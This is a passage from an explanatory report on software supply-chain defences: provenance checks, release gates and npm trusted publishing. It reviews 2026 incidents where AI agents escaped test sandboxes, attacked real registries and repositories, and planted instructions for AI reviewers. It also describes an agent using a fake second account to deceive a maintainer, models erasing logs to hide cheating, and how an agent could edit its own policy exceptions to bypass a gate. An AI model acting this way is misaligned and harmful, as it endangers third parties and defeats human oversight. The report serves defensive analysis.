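4. Take the source revision from the provenance and look for an approval of exactly that revision on main.
5. Install the image if everything agrees, and otherwise refuse it.

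The gate checks the signature before comparing the repository and branch because an attacker can write any values into an unsigned record. It also searches for an approval to connect the build to the review. Without that search, it would accept a correct build of code that nobody had approved. The search works only if the build platform itself fills in the revision, since a build step that can write that field could name an approved revision while building a different one.

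A missing record has to count as a failure. If the server rejects only images with wrong records, an attacker can get past the check by publishing an image with no records.

The shop also needs a safe source for its expectations. If it copies them from the page that offers the image, an attacker who controls the page can change both the image and the expectations. The company could sign its policy, and the shop could check the signature with a key it already has. Or the shop could record what the first release looked like and require later ones to match, which takes no effort from the company but assumes that the first release was genuine.

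### Where to put the gate

In SLSA's two examples for open-source packages, the registry can reject an upload that didn't come from the project's official repository, or the installer can reject a download that no trusted builder produced. The registry's check protects everyone, including people who have never heard of provenance, but they have to trust the registry. The installer's check works even if someone has tampered with the registry, but it protects only users who have turned it on.

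Timing also matters because an npm package can run code during installation. Ledger, which publishes its own npm packages, notes in its developer documentation that pnpm enforces its trust rules during installation, while npm verifies attestations afterwards through a separate command. By the time a user runs that command, malware may already have copied their passwords.

npm does have a gate of another kind. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced that owners can approve a staged release, one that npm is holding back from the public, only after a malware scan has finished. The scan looks at what the package contains, which provenance doesn't cover. But it may miss new malware, and it can't tell whether anyone approved the code.

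The payment company also needs a gate before its own build, because the shops' gates examine the finished image, which already contains the retry library.

### One verdict instead of all the evidence

If ten thousand shops ran every check themselves, each would need the company's build and approval records and software to process them. A verification summary removes most of this work. A checker that the shops trust examines the evidence once and signs a short verdict on the image. A source verification summary provides the same kind of verdict for a revision. Each shop verifies one signature, then confirms that the verdict is for this image, comes from the expected checker and lists a high enough level.

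This also lets the company keep its detailed records private, which is useful if they reveal the layout of its internal systems. But the shops have to trust the checker, and a dishonest or compromised one could approve any software.

A verdict can also go out of date. If researchers later discover that version 2.4 of the retry library is malicious, the summary from November will still have a valid signature. The shops therefore need either a second list, of releases the company has withdrawn, or a rule to accept only recent summaries.

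SLSA's format has a field for the policy that the checker applied, including its digest. Two releases can both pass even if somebody loosened the policy between them, but an organization that compares the two digests will at least see that the policy changed.

### Google's gate and emergency overrides

Google uses a deployment gate called Binary Authorization for Borg in its data centres, where Borg is the system that starts and manages programs. According to Google's published description, the gate checks each program against its service's own policy before Borg starts it. A policy can require, for example, that the program come from reviewed code and a trusted build system. Google built the gate mainly to stop a lone employee from running unreviewed code with access to users' data. SLSA lists the gate as a case study of use inside a single organisation.

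A service can start in audit mode, which reports violations without blocking anything. That gives its team time to find old scripts and forgotten manual builds before the gate starts blocking them. The gate also keeps checking programs while they run, because a policy may change in the meantime.

Google's engineers can override the gate in an emergency, and some override of this kind is necessary. Suppose the payment service starts charging customers twice and the fix is ready, but the second reviewer is on a plane. Without an override, somebody will probably switch the gate off entirely and may forget to switch it back on.

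A narrow override is much safer. The company could let an on-call engineer admit one image, identified by its digest, for 48 hours. The gate would immediately alert two other people, and a reviewer would read the fix on Monday. If nobody approved it by the deadline, the servers would return to the previous version. The override should require a login that the coding agent can't access, because an agent working on an urgent bug has good reason to treat it as an emergency and might use the override itself.

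The company also has to decide what the gate should do when the checking service is down. If the gate admits everything, an attacker can get past it by disabling the service, but if it refuses everything, a fault in the service blocks all releases. Signed summaries make this less of a problem because a server can store and check them offline.

### Six releases of the payment service

The table shows how four defences would handle six versions of the same release. Each column covers one defence used alone. The results are illustrative. They are derived from the definitions of the checks, and nobody has measured them. The table assumes that source evidence means approval of the final revision by two trusted people, that the provenance policy is the one above, and that the platform meets Build Level 3. It also assumes that the build is reproducible and that the rebuilder uses its own machines,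 the packages in the approved lock file and the revision in the approval record.

| Release | Source evidence | Provenance policy | Isolation | Independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched release | Passes | Passes | Nothing to stop | Matches |
| Change edited after approval | Catches it | Passes | No effect | Catches it |
| Build from an unapproved branch | Catches it | Catches it | No effect | Catches it |
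| Contaminated build cache | Passes | Passes | Prevents it | Catches it |
| Harmful dependency | Passes | Passes | No effect | Matches |
| Harmful code that was approved | Passes | Passes | No effect | Matches |

If the agent edits its code after approval and the edited version still reaches main, the provenance looks correct because it lists the right repository, branch and workflow. The gate finds the problem only if it checks whether the new revision was approved.

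A build from an unapproved branch should be the easiest case, since the platform records the branch, but somebody has to compare that record with the policy. In the June attack on Red Hat's npm packages, the malicious code never touched the protected main branch, and the provenance correctly recorded the branch it came from. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, explains that the attacker published from a throwaway branch, and that npm accepted the releases because its rule named a workflow file without specifying the branch.

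Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* traces this kind of attack to a field that many projects leave blank in their publishing rule. Filling it in takes about five minutes per package. With the field filled in, the rule would have blocked the uploads, so users wouldn't have had to inspect the branch themselves.

When a build cache is contaminated, as at TanStack, the approval and the provenance are both genuine. Isolation should keep the planted files out of the release build, but the gate can't check whether it did, so it can only accept builders whose isolation someone has already assessed. A rebuilder with its own cache gives more direct evidence of whether the planted files affected the release.

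None of the four defences catches a malicious retry library that the approved lock file lists, because the platform and the rebuilder both use it. If two reviewers approve harmful code, every later check will pass it because it matches what they approved. The records may show who approved it, which could help investigators but wouldn't protect the shops.

The independent rebuild catches three of the five bad releases, more than any other check, but it can't replace source evidence because it relies on the approval record.

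### Axios and the record that nobody required

The attacker who took over the axios maintainer's npm account on 31 March 2026 stole the maintainer's credentials and didn't forge any evidence. The maintainer's statement, which Solar Designer (2026) quoted on a security mailing list, describes a fake company, a convincing workspace on the chat service Slack and a video call. During the call, the maintainer installed malware disguised as an update, which gave the attacker the npm credentials.

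*Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) compares the registry's data for two consecutive versions of axios. The project's build workflow released the genuine 1.14.0 through trusted publishing, while the malicious 1.14.1 was published directly from the maintainer's account, without provenance. The only change to the package's own code in 1.14.1 was a new dependency, which installed a program that let the attacker control the computer remotely.

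Any tool that required provenance would have refused the new version. VentureBeat (2026) reports that checking was optional and that the registry had no rule against releases without provenance. The first infection came 89 seconds after publication. A commercial scanner flagged the package after about six minutes, too late for the first victims, and npm removed it after almost three hours. By then the security company Huntress had found at least 135 compromised systems among its customers alone. A rule requiring provenance would have applied as soon as the version was published.

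Reports differ on how the attacker logged in. VentureBeat describes a stolen long-lived token and cites Huntress's finding that the project's workflow still passed such a token to npm, which used it in preference to trusted publishing. That finding is hard to reconcile with the registry's data, which lists a trusted publisher for 1.14.0. Tafani-Dereeper reports that the project had set up trusted publishing for its 1.x versions but still used a token for the older 0.x line. In both accounts, the project still used a token after setting up trusted publishing. VentureBeat adds that npm plans to disable tokens by default for packages with trusted publishing.

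Two settings described in pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* would have helped users without any action from npm. One, which is optional, blocks releases with weaker evidence than earlier ones. The other, which is on by default, makes pnpm ignore any version less than a day old, and both malicious versions were gone long before they reached that age.

The rule about weaker evidence can also block legitimate releases. *Trust policy downgrades*, from the documentation of another package manager, aube, lists harmless explanations for weaker evidence, including a maintainer publishing a fix by hand and a project releasing its older versions differently from its newer ones. Axios fits the second explanation, so a legitimate 0.x release could have triggered the rule simply because it was published with the old token. If a team then exempted axios altogether, it would have let in the malicious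 0.30.4, so an exception should name one exact version that someone has checked.

### SlugFest and the names that changed hands

Bloom Security found that when a package's owner set up trusted publishing, npm identified the permitted GitHub repository by its owner and name. If the repository was later renamed, moved or deleted, a stranger could register the old name and publish new versions of the package without stealing any credentials. Bloom called the flaw SlugFest. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that the exposed packages had more than a million combined downloads a month.

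GitHub gives each repository a permanent number and already included it in the identity token, but npm did not check the number until a package's first release from that repository. *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (Lakshmanan, 2026) quotes Bloom's Golan Myers, who compared the check to a lock that looks at "the address on the door rather than who owns the house".

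Bloom tested the whole attack on its own packages, and the resulting release had valid provenance. The attacker's repository would have the real one's old name, so a shop whose policy listed only that name would accept the release. This is why the payment service's policy above includes a permanent number. Myers told Zorz that nobody knows whether an attacker ever used the flaw.

Bloom reported the problem on 6 June 2026, and GitHub announced its fix on 2 October. According to Lakshmanan, a new publishing rule now expires after 48 hours unless the project successfully publishes first, and the first release ties the rule to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub didn't say whether it had also tied older rules to that identity if they had already been used to publish. According to Bloom, those rules weren't exposed, so the question probably matters less than it seems.

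The same update also stopped npm from accepting publishing tokens from workflows triggered by a comment. The August attack on openapi-react-query-codegen began with such a comment.

Bloom also counted how often coding agents install packages. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, gives Bloom's figure for developers' machines as close to 350 a month, not counting indirect dependencies. Bloom sells protection against such installations, so it benefits from a high number. But even a tenth of that would be too many for a person to check by hand, so an automatic gate has to do it.

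### Plugin4Shell and the pin that nobody checked

Plug-ins for coding agents change after people review them, just as packages do. A marketplace can pin each plug-in to the reviewed commit. Users should then keep getting the reviewed files, whatever the owner later does to the repository.

*Plugin4Shell*, a report by AIR, the security company that discovered the flaw, found that this protection failed in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned commit but didn't confirm that the files it received belonged to that commit. Whoever controlled a plug-in's repository could make the request return different code, which would then run with all the user's permissions, even if the user had installed a reviewed plug-in from a marketplace they trusted.

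Trent (2026) adds in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plug-in without the user doing anything. According to Trent, after AIR reported the flaw in June, Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had no fix for the Copilot program when AIR published its findings in September. Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it and directed users to another product.

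AIR sells its own marketplace and advertises that its customers were safe, but its technical claim looks sound, since two of the vendors changed their products. AIR also argues that no marketplace could fully fix the flaw, because the agent turns the pin into files on the user's computer.

The payment service could have the same problem. Suppose a shop's gate checks and approves the image called "payment-service 1.8", and the server then downloads "payment-service 1.8" again. If somebody has changed what the name points to in the meantime, the server installs an image that no gate has checked. The gate should pass on the digest it approved, and the server should spend a few seconds checking that the file matches that digest before starting it.

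### Who may change the rules

An attacker who can't forge the records may be able to change the gate's rules instead. On npm, access to a package owner's account is enough. According to npm's documentation, an owner can edit or remove a publishing rule at any time, and the change applies immediately. Since September, a package can also have several rules, which GitHub describes as independent and additive, so an intruder could add a loose rule and leave the strict one in place.

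Unequal permissions can make such a change hard to undo. Tafani-Dereeper reports that during the axios attack, a second maintainer noticed the compromise but had fewer rights than the stolen account. The maintainer therefore couldn't remove the intruder, who was deleting other people's warnings, and had to ask npm to step in.

A coding agent may be able to bypass the check without stealing anything. In an example setup from pnpm (2025), the rule against weaker evidence and its list of exceptions are a few lines in one of the project's own files. If the payment company does the same, its agent can edit those lines along with the code. Suppose the agent needs a new version of the retry library and the rule blocks it. The agent could add that version to the exceptions and retry the installation, which would then succeed. It might treat this as fixing a configuration error.

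The extra line would appear in the reviewer's diff, but by then the package would already have run on the agent's machine, with access to whatever the agent could reach. If the reviewer overlooks the line, the exception becomes part of an approved revision and applies to everyone who builds the project.

The agent could also undo the check if it can edit the gate or the policy. It could make the gate skip the search for an approval, or report violations without blocking them. It could also add its own branch to those the policy accepts. The platform would then sign accurate provenance, the gate would accept the release as meeting the policy, and the checker would issue a genuine summary with the result PASSED. An auditor who compared the records with the current policy would find no mistake.

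The company should therefore keep the policy, the exceptions and the gate's code in a repository that the agent can't write to, and require two people to approve any change to it. For packages, the company can run its own registry between its computers and npm and enforce the rules there, so that the agent can't get around them by editing files in its working folder. The agent could still request an exception and give its reasons, and a person could grant it for one version and a limited time.

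These separate permissions fail if the same administrator's login opens both repositories and an agent is working in that administrator's session, because the agent can then change the code and the rules together. The shops are better protected because each can keep its own policy on machines that the company and its agent can't reach, though a shop loses that protection if it lets its own agent manage the server. Even if the company's agent had rewritten every rule at the company, a shop that still required approval by two named people would refuse the release.

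## What AI agents have done to software pipelines

The payment company's agent is invented, but in 2026 real agents attacked repositories, build platforms and package registries. One of them, hackerbot-claw, seems to have had no other purpose. The others were supposed to attack simulated targets in security tests, but went on to attack real ones.

### hackerbot-claw

In late February, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw began looking for public projects whose build workflows it could exploit. The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (Sharma, 2026, *hackerbot-claw*). This description is weak evidence that no person steered it, and Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous".

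Datadog, a monitoring company, was among the targets. Its researchers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, give a third account, and the three disagree about the size of the campaign:

| Source | Period | Targets | Pull requests | Where the agent's code ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | 21 February to 2 March | At least 7 repositories | At least 12 | "At least 4" targets in one passage, "at least 6" in another |
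| Cohen | 20 to 28 February | 6 projects | 14 | 3 repositories |
| Hamsen and colleagues | 27 February to 2 March | 9 repositories in 6 organisations | 16 | 1 repository, counting only Datadog's own |

Datadog's figures for targets and pull requests are probably the best, because its researchers had GitHub's log of the account's activity. Successes are harder to count, since researchers have to infer many of them from build logs. Cohen confirmed that the agent's code ran in three projects, and Datadog confirmed a fourth, so four is a safe minimum.

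Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for vulnerabilities, suffered the worst damage. On 28 February one of its workflows ran code from the agent's pull request, which stole an access token. Nineteen minutes later the attacker used the token to push a commit directly to the repository. According to Sharma's summary of a disclosure by Aqua Security, Trivy's developer, the attacker also made the repository private, deleted all releases between versions 0.27.0 and 0.69.1, and uploaded a suspicious file to a marketplace as part of Trivy's code editor extension. Aqua said that people who had installed Trivy as a container image or through a package manager should not be affected.

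The agent also stole a token from awesome-go, a popular list of Go software, after six attempts over 18 hours. The token would have let it change code and merge pull requests, but Sharma found that the repositories other than Trivy stayed intact.

At Datadog, an automated reviewer raised an alert 33 seconds after the first malicious pull request. By then the build had already run the agent's command, but the command failed. A second attempt 18 minutes later worked, and the agent pushed a harmless commit to a new branch. It got no further because Datadog's rules require a pull request for every change to main, restrict who can change tags, and stop automated workflows from approving pull requests. The workflow also had no important secrets to steal. This is Datadog's account of its own defences, but it admits that the agent exploited one of its workflows, which makes the rest easier to believe.

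The agent also tried to manipulate other AI systems. It sent Datadog two bug reports containing instructions for the model that sorts them, and the model ignored the instructions. In another project, it replaced an AI reviewer's instruction file with text telling it to post a false approval. The reviewer, which ran on Claude, refused and warned the maintainers. It could only read and comment, so following the instructions would not have changed any code. That limit matters because models don't always refuse. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker allowed 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of getting Claude Opus 4.6 to follow a planted instruction.

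### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The models ran as agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and got software packages from an internal registry, Artifactory. The agents used previously unknown vulnerabilities in that registry to reach the internet, then searched Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for answers to their tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of this activity came from a research model it never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

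Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems and login details left exposed online to run their own code on 41 production servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they reached the build system. They changed a private repository, opened a draft pull request and started the repository's automated build, which sent a signal over the network. The change was never merged, released or deployed.

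A separate attack targeted OpenAI itself. From 9 July, an agent worked to replace a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache, and succeeded. The replacement kept the trusted image's name but held contents the agent had chosen. The agent was trying to get its assigned target machine to run the replacement, which would have let it complete its test. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. A private registry is a sensible place to enforce rules on packages, but the agents escaped through this one, so a company that relies on a private registry has to protect it as carefully as its build platform.

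OpenAI missed an early chance to stop the agents. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI connected its models to the breach only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed an attack by a culprit it couldn't identify. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research have since reviewed the models' behaviour, and METR (2026) describes several visits to OpenAI's premises to examine transcripts.

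Some of the earlier behaviour came from agents doing ordinary office work. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't open. The agent tried to break into Artifactory to get internet access. The attempt failed, but this case is closer to the payment company's situation than a hacking test would be, because nobody had asked the agent to attack anything.

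### Anthropic's three affected organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had been able to reach two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

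The incident closest to a supply chain attack involved Claude Mythos 5. The model found an instruction in a simulated company's documents to install a Python package that didn't exist. It created an account on the real PyPI registry and published a malicious package under that name, expecting the simulated company to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's automated security removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The model stole credentials from the scanner and used them to get into more of the security company's systems.

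The model had not chosen any of these victims. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) therefore argues that the boundary of such a test must include the scanners and other systems that run published packages, as well as the machine the agent works on.

In the other two incidents, the models broke into websites and databases. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose domain name happened to match a fictional target's, and continued the attack after recognising that the systems were real. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target had nothing to do with the test.

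### False identities in a UK government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

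In the most serious case, Mythos 5 treated a real open-source project as connected to its simulated target. It proposed a change that looked like a bug fix but contained malware. Sinan Can Demir, a student, noticed the malware and warned the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent argued with Demir, then used a second account to pose as a satisfied user who had reviewed the code. Demir briefly doubted his conclusion but confirmed it by running the code in an isolated environment. The maintainer closed the pull request.

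The agent planned to delay the second account's comment by a few minutes so that it would look independent, according to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report (reproduced in Willison, 2026). It also left a fake message for other AI agents saying that the pull request was approved and waiting to be merged.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions had less effect. OpenAI (2026) explains that the model reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public, and exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, though the setup didn't work.

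### How far misconfiguration explains these cases

Anthropic attributes its incidents mainly to a misconfigured test environment. Its testing partner, Irregular, ran machines with internet access, but the models were told they had none. The models therefore mistook real systems for part of the exercise, which Anthropic considers closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. OpenAI gives the same explanation for a separate incident in Irregular's tests, in which an OpenAI model broke into a real website.

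The explanation doesn't fully apply to the other cases. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, but it gave some runs the wrong task instructions, which made the task look impossible to solve as intended. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI also blames impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

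Misconfiguration explains how an agent reached a real system better than it explains why the agent continued. Early in the PyPI run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then dismissed the concern, partly on the grounds that the computers' calendars showed the year 2026.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this further for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the attack on the open-source project in a simulation and edited the summary the agent receives of its earlier work. Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample after they made 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. When asked in the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked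 in 3 of 25 samples. Most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm.

Newer models don't necessarily behave better. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of simulated runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The researchers had switched off OpenAI's safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of this, and the model may have acted more freely because it suspected it was in a simulation. In the scenarios that most often provoked attacks, adding one sentence to the instructions to clarify scope cut attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

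GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission and received only an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as consent, even after identifying it as automated. The payment company therefore shouldn't accept an agent's statement that somebody approved a change, and should require the approval to come from the reviewer's own login.

### Which records would have shown a mismatch

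In several of these cases the agent held valid credentials, so checking who had logged in would have found nothing wrong. The table shows how the five matches apply to the cases closest to a software release, assuming the project kept the relevant records and somebody checked them.

| Case | Match affected | What would have shown it | What would have looked normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit pushed to Trivy | Review | No approval for the new revision | The push, made with a valid token |
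| File added to Trivy's extension | Publication | No build record from the project for that file | The upload, made with a valid token |
| Change to Hugging Face's private repository | Review and source, if it had led to a release | No approval, and the wrong branch in the build record | The login and the build platform |
| Image replaced in OpenAI's cache | Installation | A digest that differed from the trusted image's | The image's name |
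| Malicious package on PyPI | None | Nothing | The upload, made by the name's registered owner |
| Pull request in AISI's test | None, if the maintainer had approved it | Nothing after the approval | The whole release |

The Trivy commit shows why a record of who moved a branch isn't enough. Sharma found that GitHub listed Aqua's own bot as the account that pushed it. An auditor looking for unfamiliar names could have missed the commit, even though it had no recorded approval.

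The automated build at Hugging Face would have been hard to spot while it ran, because projects routinely build unapproved branches to test them. The mismatch between the built code and the approved code would have mattered only at a release, where a gate could have blocked it.

Records don't help with the PyPI package, because no approved source or earlier version existed to compare it with. Mythos 5 could also have published accurate provenance for its own malicious code. A list of accepted packages would have kept the package out, as with the unregistered names in llms.txt files.

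The pull request in AISI's test would have been the most dangerous case if the maintainer had given in, because the approval would have been genuine. Requiring approval from two trusted people would have forced the agent to deceive a second person, since the supporter it invented had no authority to approve anything.

According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent responded to the accusation by replacing its malware with a new variant while claiming to have corrected a mistake. Tying approvals to one revision would have guarded against this, because an approval of the earlier revision would not have covered the replacement.

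Agents may also try to falsify the evidence. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide that they had cheated. These attempts didn't affect the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors used.

### What the public record leaves open

No agent in these reports secretly altered a production release at its own developer. OpenAI's agents came closest on 19 July, when they obtained access tokens for several services, including the automated build system of OpenAI's research environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or on how its products work. Outsiders can't confirm this by rebuilding the products, because the source code isn't public.

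The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened. Anthropic searched test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and OpenAI concentrated on training and evaluation. Neither published account compares released products with the changes people had approved. An agent that altered a release might also leave few signs, since organisations with intruders on their own servers noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

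The published figures don't show how often coding agents do such things in everyday work either. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 came from a difficult hacking task with safeguards switched off. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for its products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise systems outside a test by a factor of more than 100. That result is encouraging, but it comes from preliminary experiments by the company that sells those products.

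### Keeping release rights away from agents

Datadog's main advice is to keep a model away from the credentials used to act on its output. Suppose the payment company uses a model to label incoming pull requests. One step writes the pull request's title to a file. The model can read only that file and write its answer only to one other file, and it has no GitHub token. A final step without a model checks that the answer is one of three permitted labels, then uses a token to apply it. A planted instruction could then produce a wrong label, but it couldn't change the code.

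Releases can follow the same pattern. The agent proposes changes to the retry code, and a separate workflow, which the agent can't start or edit, builds and publishes them after approval. But the agent can no longer finish a release by itself, so an urgent fix has to wait for a person.

Withholding credentials from an agent also isn't enough if it can find others. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a single public dataset. Datadog has therefore been removing unused secrets from thousands of repositories and replacing permanent tokens with ones that expire quickly and allow only a few actions.

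The build instructions need separate control because anyone who can edit a release workflow can use its credentials. On GitHub, a project can restrict those credentials to workflows on protected branches. With this restriction, if the payment company's agent rewrites the release workflow on its own branch, the new version cannot publish. Workflow files also need the same human review as the verification policy and the agent's instruction files. The AI reviewer that hackerbot-claw targeted recommended human review of its own instruction file after refusing the false approval.

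Alerts can catch what these barriers miss. Datadog's system monitors pull requests and pushes, so it wouldn't detect a package uploaded directly to a registry with a stolen token. To catch such uploads, the company could run a program that compares each new version in the registry with a list of planned releases and alerts two people if one isn't listed. This would also have flagged the malicious TanStack versions. But the alert comes after publication, and the PyPI package reached 15 systems within an hour, so somebody has to be able to withdraw a release quickly.

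That person also needs clear authority to act. OpenAI's staff saw the warning in June and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The agent should also have no access to the alerting system, since the secrets exposed at OpenAI included credentials for its security monitoring tool.

OpenAI is relying more on programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a weakness in this method. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5 had concluded in its reasoning that nothing was real. An alert for an unplanned release would still have worked, because it depends on what appears in the registry, not on what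 the agent believed.
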